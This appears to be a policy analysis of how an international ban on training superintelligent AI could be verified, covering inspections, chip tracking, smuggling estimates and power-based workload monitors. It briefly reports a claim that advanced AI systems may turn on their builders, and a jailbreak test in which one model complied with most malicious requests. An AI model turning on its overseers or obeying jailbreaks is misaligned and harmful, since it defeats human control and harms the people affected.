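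The numbers are invented, and assuming a constant monthly chance of detection favours inspectors, since a few engineers making plans are harder to find than a running data centre. The delay must also include the time needed to stop the project. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that discovering a prohibited training run after someone has finished and copied the model gives no warning. With a six-year delay, the time scientists needed to report the illegal CFC-11, a two-year project would have a 72% chance of success.

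Inspection can't deter a state from leaving openly, because an open exit doesn't depend on secrecy. A state has reason to leave once R falls below zero, meaning its leaders would rather race than keep the ban. All four great-power agreements that have ended did so through notice or expiry, not because someone completed a secret project. The main question for the ban's legal survival is therefore what could lower R in Washington or Beijing over fifteen years, while compliance depends more on q.

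### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. In their model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also learn where a country's defences are weak and which buildings to bomb. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheat without giving the other side such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

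Coe and Vaynman test this argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they might expose weaknesses. Naval limits were easier to accept because spies could monitor the construction of large warships without inspectors. Governments had other motives in all these cases, so although the evidence shows that concerns about inspections are common, it is less clear how often they were decisive.

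Inspectors at an AI data centre could learn a lot that is unrelated to compliance. Daley's examples include how quickly a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training. Better monitoring instruments would help only partly, because they are also better for spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this argument about small satellites and AI.

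How severe the problem is depends on what a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires large plants and takes a long time, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which could be done quickly on almost any military base. The second ban would need far more intrusive inspections. By the same logic, a ceiling on training in large data centres should be easier to accept than the research limits in MIRI's draft, which would require monitoring what scientists work on.

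Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a government that controls the press and keeps much of its affairs secret than for one in an open society where civilian companies own the relevant sites. The same inspection rules would therefore probably be more dangerous for China than for the United States.

Their model assumes that monitoring may miss a violation but never reports one that didn't happen. Real monitoring also produces false alarms, and governments have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven, partly because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects opponents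 of an AI agreement to present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Governments would then demand more access, which would increase the other side's fear of espionage.

### One chip, many uses

Most technologies have both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are limited and others are not by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some at several points in time, and compared the results with what negotiators achieved.

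| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, later space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", and AI chips seem to belong there. The data set excludes components such as microprocessors, but they write that most of the excluded technologies would fall into that cell and that no international agreement limits them. They add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that a ban on dangerous AI is impossible.

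A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart. An attempt to freeze American and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because military missiles and space rockets looked too similar. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their military missiles in underground silos at isolated sites, which looked nothing like civilian launch centres, and agreements became possible.

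Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would have to distinguish prohibited training from smaller training runs and from running existing models, all of which can use the same chips. They wouldn't need to know whether a model was civilian or military, because the ban would prohibit training superintelligence for any purpose. Training clusters are large and use a lot of electricity, which is why Daley places them somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to detect. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Nuclear technology may pose the most similar detection problem, but far more of the economy depends on AI chips than on enrichment plants, so inspections would expose more commercial secrets.

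### Fixed terms and the right to leave

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a treaty with an end date can be a more serious commitment than a permanent one. Governments that can't predict who will gain from an agreement may refuse a permanent one or break it later, but they can keep a temporary one until it is time to renegotiate. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided export quotas among countries whose production was growing at very different rates. Its members kept cooperating through successive agreements and renegotiated the quotas several times, with Brazil's share falling from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

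She also found that, in a random sample of 234 agreements, those facing this kind of uncertainty were more likely to have a fixed term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) studies in detail, began with a 25-year term. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but America's European allies insisted on one, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

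Governments negotiating an AI ban would face great uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, who would have won the race and how much compute a dangerous model needs, so a fixed term would suit them under Koremenos's theory. But if an AI ban lapsed as New START did, the race could restart within months, whereas the worst result of a coffee agreement lapsing is probably a fall in prices. An indefinite ban with scheduled reviews of its thresholds would provide some of the flexibility of a fixed term without that risk.

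International agreements usually let members withdraw. In the same sample, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70% of agreements had withdrawal provisions and 19% had escape clauses, which let members suspend obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or fixed term. Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't settle whether members could leave, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has default rules on ending a treaty, as *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains.

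*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) reviews the theory that exit clauses attract members, who know they can leave if circumstances change, and that long notice periods prevent sudden opportunistic exits. For an AI ban, a year's notice would be useful only if inspectors could stay for the whole year. The notice would also give the other side a year to prepare for a race, and neither government could be sure that the other had not already started.

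### Whether the United States and China want the same thing

The case for a shared interest rests mainly on the fear of losing control. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to attack its owner, but Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that, under current conditions, advanced AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. Many researchers would dispute that. He also fears that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to end American democracy. If leaders in both countries believed even a weaker version of his view, G would shrink, because winning the race might be a disaster for the winner too.

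Kokotajlo's precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials cooperated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. The example shows well that enemies can work together against a common threat. But the alliance lasted only about four years and broke down once the threat had gone, which is not encouraging for a ban meant to last fifteen.

Chinese statements express concern about AI without endorsing a ban. In its readout of the September summit, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China called for the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI together and to keep it under human control. In Shenzhen, Xi repeated the point about control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. Lonergan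 adds that Beijing regards AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's own security, which gives it a separate reason to fear systems it can't control. Yet in its latest five-year plan, China also aims to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

American officials have mostly argued for winning the AI race. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chatham House describes his administration's AI Action Plan as an attempt to shield the industry from strict regulation. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has argued for more openness between the two leading AI powers, but they could be open about incidents and still race each other.

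The AI company Anthropic makes the fullest argument that an American lead over China is safer than parity. Its *2028* (2026) contends that tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies copying American models could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would leave time for precautions, and Anthropic thinks it would also give Washington more influence in safety talks with Beijing. As evidence that Chinese companies are less careful, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

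Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. More importantly, the argument compares a large American lead with a close race, so it doesn't cover a verified ban. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, and perhaps more than a decade if only humans did the research, so even a 24-month lead might not be enough.

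The United States and China may rarely want the same agreement at the same time. Daley notes that a leading country that expects a small advantage to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to join an agreement that weakens it. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a Plan A author concedes that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, while the United States would have more. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up would appeal to China but be hard for the United States to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment.

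A ban is most attractive to the United States and China when neither is confident of winning, and that balance would have to last. An American president who saw the country's lead narrowing under the ban might decide to leave while it could still use what remained. China might be content to stay while it was short of chips, but less so once it could make its own. Having only two essential parties makes the ban easier to renegotiate when circumstances change, since Washington and Beijing wouldn't need the consent of a hundred other governments, but it also lets either of them end the ban alone.

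A collapse would also become more dangerous the longer the ban had lasted. A ceiling on training lets everyone behind the leader catch up, so a new race would start with more competitors close together. Kokotajlo expects they would also have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the pause began, because people keep building data centres under Plan A. A stricter ban would slow that growth, but probably not stop it while companies could still run existing models. A more frightening collapse raises R, but more hardware shortens breakout time and so raises q. Kokotajlo proposes that both sides agree in advance to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, which would return them to roughly where they started. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

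### How a ban could fail from within

A ban may have to outlast the governments that sign it. George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, and a future president could probably leave an AI ban the same way. Xi's successor might also judge the danger of AI differently than he does.

Doubt about the danger would probably grow with time. Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. A successful ban would prevent the disasters that might keep voters and leaders afraid, while the delayed medicines and lost economic growth would remain visible. If an accident had prompted the ban, most people would remember it after five years, but after fifteen a new generation of officials might think engineers had since solved the problem.

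Companies would have strong reasons to encourage that doubt. Chatham House put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected AI investment in China to reach $98 billion in 2025. A ban that let these companies keep selling access to existing models would reduce their losses and might make them more willing to accept it, but it would also leave them with the money to lobby against the ban.

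Another weakness is enforcement inside each country. *A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals with compute thresholds, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. Such regulators are hard to imagine in a one-party state, where local officials would do much of the daily enforcement. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, so an AI company that made a province rich and famous could expect their help in getting through inspections.

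During China's national clean-air campaign from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Matters improved once the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Much of the illegal CFC-11 came from around the same two provinces.

Regulators may not need formal independence, however. China's nuclear regulators work within ministries led by the Party and alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by most accounts they do their job well. The Party also has committees inside many technology companies, and these committees could report violations if Beijing wanted them to. American regulators would have different weaknesses, since Congress could cut their budget and a president could appoint people who disliked the ban.

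A ban that suits the American and Chinese governments may not deter their companies, because a company would keep most of the profit from a secret project but suffer only a small part of the harm if the ban collapsed. If American intelligence discovered a large training run in Shandong, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Beijing could help by quickly shutting the project down and showing foreign inspectors the evidence, but the inspectors might also learn things about the site that China would rather keep secret.

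## Controlling new AI chips from factory to data centre

Even if Washington and Beijing both intended to comply with a ban, they would have to account for millions of new AI chips a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas secret data centres could be hard to find because several small ones may soon be able to train one model together. Tracking new chips would not cover chips made before the ban, which inspectors would have to find in other ways.

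### From lithography machine to server rack

Production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each is about the size of a bus and has few possible buyers, so inspectors could list and visit every one. ASML also maintains the machines, so a factory that refused inspection would gradually stop working if the company withdrew its engineers. Older deep-ultraviolet machines would be harder to control. ASML has sold many of them to China, where factories use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and causes more defects.

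The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the chips that do the computing. At its factories, known as fabs, inspectors could count wafers in and out and lock away the masks, the stencils that carry each chip's design. Shutting down a fab would be very costly, because AI is a small part of its business. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and network equipment used much of the rest. A dishonest fab could hide AI wafers among those made for other products, or report good wafers as scrap.

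AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chip quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large quantities, and the same four designers took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Inspectors could therefore seal the stacking equipment without stopping phone production.

The main weakness at this stage is stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls closed that market. That is enough for almost 900,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Negotiations over a ban would probably give buyers much longer to prepare.

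Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC aims to process 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Packaging is the natural place to give each AI chip a serial number and register it, because this is where the finished chip first exists as a single object. Inspectors would also have to check rejected chips, since a factory could report working ones as defective. Chips can also be sent abroad for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes chips that travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, supposedly for testing, and in some cases on to Hong Kong.

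Other companies build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine. Inspectors could check serial numbers against the register and seal the cases, but people can move labels and seals. US prosecutors allege that three people connected with the server maker Supermicro used replica servers and swapped identification labels to deceive auditors.

After the sale, inspectors could compare what a company bought with what it has installed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went. By the time inspectors find such a gap, someone could have moved the chips anywhere.

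The Megaspeed case also shows why the company that sells the chips shouldn't keep the register. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects the allegation (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

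### Registers, location checks and production caps

No international chip register exists. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, three include inspections of fabs, and only two (MIRI's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues) would cap production. A register would record each chip's owner and location from packaging until it was destroyed. A cap would limit how many chips could enter the register each year, and inspectors could check compliance against the number of memory stacks and packaged chips.

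A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it. Inspectors could count chips in person and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but it does require a lot of access. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key it stores and then sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 km away and can't be in China.

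Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could disable such checks or route them through other computers. Rerouting adds delay, so it can make a chip look farther away but never closer. To make a chip look closer, its owner would have to extract the secret key and put a copy near the server, which is why Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. Disabling the check is a more serious problem, because a chip that stops replying might be broken, disconnected or in another country, and someone would have to go and check. Under some proposals, chips would stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, so a stolen chip would soon be useless. Timing is also too imprecise near borders, and couldn't reliably show whether a chip was in northern Vietnam or southern China.

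The United States is about to try a limited version of these controls. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia privately told a congressman it could be done, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America.

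| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US export licences for advanced chips | In force |
| US licences for some overseas data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies | In force since 19 November |
| Nvidia software that can report chip locations | Nvidia has announced that it will require this of specialised AI cloud customers outside the US |
| Location or inventory checks on exported advanced chips (Chip Security Act) | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
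| US pressure on allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China (Match Act) | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
| Rewards for reporting chip smuggling | Passed by the Senate in May, not law |
| International register, fab inspections and production caps | Proposed only |

The Chip Security Act may be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of location checks, and would give it a year to impose any requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right that owners can prepare for an audit they expect. The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US, and China would be unlikely to accept a register that left those chips out.

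### How many chips have evaded US controls

American export controls on China provide the best evidence of how chips are smuggled. In the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they used false shipping records and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million for the scheme.

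Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hsu's chips as having reached China. They are a small share of the country's compute, but 1,776 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two weeks.

Larger cases have followed. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (roughly, "The United States investigates an alleged diversion of servers to China") warns against confusing two figures in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They separately allege that at least $510 million worth were sent to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Neither he nor the Supermicro defendants have been convicted.

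Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One started from public allegations about chips leaving legitimate suppliers, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

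The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have detected a quarter of it, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Other evidence suggests that the total is large but doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But when C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, searched trade records for individual diverted shipments, it could identify only 50, worth about $13.4 million.

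A newer estimate is higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million to 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, by assuming that the chips account for all the power. If the figure includes cooling and the rest of each server, there are fewer chips.

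### Slowing a rival and enforcing a ban together

These figures probably overstate how many chips would escape under a ban. The US never tried to cut China off completely. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), which cites House committee records. Some of those chips may not have arrived. Smugglers also had to deceive only the US government, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China and the authorities there often ignore the trade.

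If both governments enforced a ban, Beijing could prosecute the sellers and promptly compare its import records with Malaysia's export records. Chips would also be listed by serial number in a shared register from the start. Large-scale smuggling by companies would be much harder. The evidence from export controls is less useful for predicting whether a government would secretly divert chips from its own factories, because China did not need to do that to obtain American chips.

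A ban would also need to stop far more of the leakage than export controls do. Even if smugglers take 3% of the world's chips, export controls can leave the United States with a large advantage, which may be all that Washington wanted. But the state in the earlier example needed only 2,000 H100s, less than one in 10,000 of the chips that existed at the end of 2025. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would leak over fifteen years at constant production. The 20 million figure is a round assumption, similar to the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

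| Share of new chips that escapes | If factories make 20 million a year | If a cap limits them to 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 million | 900,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000 |

Many of these chips would wear out within the fifteen years, and they would be spread among buyers in different countries, so the totals exaggerate what any one violator could use. Even so, 3,000 working H100s in one place could reach MIRI's limit in about ten days, though they would need 27 years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. Tracking that loses one chip in 10,000 would therefore be adequate for a high threshold but far too loose for MIRI's.

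### China's chip industry

China is already building a second supply chain for AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips this year. That share reflects scarce imports as well as Chinese progress, and the volumes are still modest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

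CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, estimates that China is three to five years behind TSMC in making logic chips, and that CXMT, China's leading memory company, is three to four years behind its foreign competitors. Chinese engineers have reportedly built parts of prototype EUV machines, but the machines are probably far from reliable. China's chip output is growing faster than its chip quality. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Memory probably limits China's production of AI chips more than logic does, because US controls have largely ended imports of high-bandwidth memory.

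If China stays three to five years behind in logic chips, its fabs will match TSMC's 2026 technology between 2029 and 2031. A fifteen-year ban that began in 2028 would then have at least twelve years left. Koopmanschap and Barten may well be right that the supply chain is unlikely to disperse "in the coming years", but the ban would need it to stay concentrated for longer than that. Scher and colleagues warn that the supply chain's bottlenecks become more likely to loosen the longer governments wait for an agreement.

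The ban could still work if China had its own chip supply chain, because inspectors could work at SMIC and Huawei as well as TSMC, and a third country would still find it hard to build a comparable industry. The supply chain would matter more if China left the ban. In 2026 the United States and its allies can still restrict most of the equipment and memory that China needs to expand chip production quickly. By the late 2030s they might no longer be able to, and China could start producing chips for an AI race as soon as it left.

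A ban on AI chips would not stop companies from improving processors for phones and games, which already use most of the advanced wafers produced. By 2040 an ordinary graphics card might do what an H100 does now. The register would then have to cover far more owners or become less useful.

### Whether a secret chip factory is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today. Such a fab would need a large clean building, a lot of power and pure water, hundreds of specialised machines and engineers who can run them. Many of the machines come from a handful of suppliers who would notice an unexplained order. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fabs to become easier to hide if slower chips become sufficient, because simpler fabs can make those. But even a simple fab would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

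Secretly taking wafers from a known fab looks much easier. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, 2,000 chips require about 70 wafers. If the chips were only a third as fast, a state would need about 200 wafers for the same performance. That is about 0.3% of what SMIC is forecast to process in a month this year. Fabs routinely scrap more wafers than that, so inspectors who relied on production totals would probably miss the theft.

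The thief would also need memory and packaging, and inspectors would be counting at those factories too. A private smuggler would have trouble falsifying all three counts, but a government that controlled the companies might manage it, especially if it had stockpiled memory before the ban. Inspectors would therefore need to track individual wafers, including scrapped ones, and see the scrap destroyed.

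### Halting production or tracking it

The alternative is to stop making AI chips. MIRI's draft would do this only as a fallback, at factories that inspectors can't track. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a general halt would be feasible because so few factories are involved. A halt would also be simpler to verify, since it is easier to confirm that a sealed machine is idle than to account for everything a working one produces.

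Closing every advanced fab would stop the supply of new phones and computers. Sealing only the HBM stacking and CoWoS lines would do much less damage outside AI, because almost nobody else uses them. The suppliers would still lose a lot of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that aren't state-owned. South Korea and Taiwan would bear much of the cost of an agreement negotiated mainly by Washington and Beijing, and would expect compensation.

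Halting production would also gradually reduce the world's stock of AI chips. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about a fifth of the original stock would still work after fifteen years. This decline would lengthen breakout times, whereas tracked production would shorten them. But companies couldn't replace broken chips, so the existing AI services that the ban is supposed to preserve would slowly shrink. Allowing a small, capped amount of production would avoid this, though some chips would be diverted to unauthorised users.

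A threshold as low as MIRI's seems to require a halt or a very small cap, because ordinary tracking would have to be almost perfect for fifteen years. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, tracking would probably be enough while the United States and China cooperated. Either approach needs inspectors in Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its work. China claims the island and the United States arms it, so the two governments would have to agree on who sends the inspectors and whose authority they act under.

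## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A chip register can show which chips a declared data centre contains, but not whether they are serving customers or training a prohibited model, since both jobs use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could find out by reading the code, but owners have strong reasons to refuse. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may come to guard AI code and parameters as closely as they guard the locations of nuclear weapons.

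Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divide verification into four questions: whether the owner did the declared work, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared chips did any other work, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. The first three concern declared facilities. Good answers to two of them are worth little without the third, because a cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering.

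Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions alone. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running some of the work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. They conclude that violators could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, well above MIRI's limit of 80 H100-years.

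Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method in their catalogue would take to design and install. They also include two methods that restrict what chips can do, one by switching them off and the other by limiting the connections between them.

| Method | What the owner has to reveal | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Number and location of chips | High, under 1 year |
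| Inspectors who read code | Code, and probably much about the models | Medium, 1 to 2 years |
| Comparing power and network use with earlier recordings | Code, but only while inspectors make the recordings | High, under 2 years |
| Limiting connections between chips | Number of chips and how they are wired | High, 1 to 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Code, data and models, but only to a secured computer | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
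| Secure processor attached to each chip | In principle, only whether the chip kept the rules | Medium, 2 to 5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They published the estimates in November 2024, and no government has yet made such an effort.

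### Switching chips off

The easiest thing to verify is that a chip is not in use. The owner lists the chips and disconnects them. Inspectors check the serial numbers, seal the equipment and install cameras. They learn how many chips there are and where they are, without seeing any code.

If the owner shuts down the whole building, a power meter provides a second check. The meter is less useful if ordinary computers in the building still need electricity. In that case, Scher and Thiergart suggest, the owner could take the AI chips out of their racks and stack them on a table in front of a camera. Most errors would come from mundane failures, such as a miscounted rack or a broken camera, and inspectors could usually resolve them by returning to check.

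### Inspectors and employees

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would station inspectors on site or have them visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors learn little about how chips are used by only counting them, but if they also read the code, they can often tell with existing equipment whether it trains a large model.

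That access puts the owner's secrets at risk. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Inspectors might also misunderstand complicated code, or be unable to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips are running.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. The published contributor lists for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini include 287 and 1,254 people respectively, and any large secret project would need at least some people like these to stay silent. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection did more to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme than a decade of suspicion about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a project needs and how loyal they are. As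 AI does more of the research, fewer people may be able to reveal a violation.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip's power use rises and falls in patterns that depend on the work it is doing. Inspectors could read the code once, record the power pattern of the permitted work, and then watch only for departures from that pattern. They would have to see the code again whenever the owner made a major change.

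The newest test of this idea is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a preprint from 24 November. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and standing idle). The resulting monitor compared overlapping five-second stretches of current with those recordings and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row looked different. It detected all 188 bursts of training he had placed among permitted work on the test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

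These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice, but other flaws in the recordings made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm, and testing it on a known piece of training exposed only some of these flaws.

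Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, trained software on examples of permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp's software identified training correctly 97% of the time from a chip's electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both detected some kinds of disguised training that were missing from their examples less often, in one case only 43% of the time.

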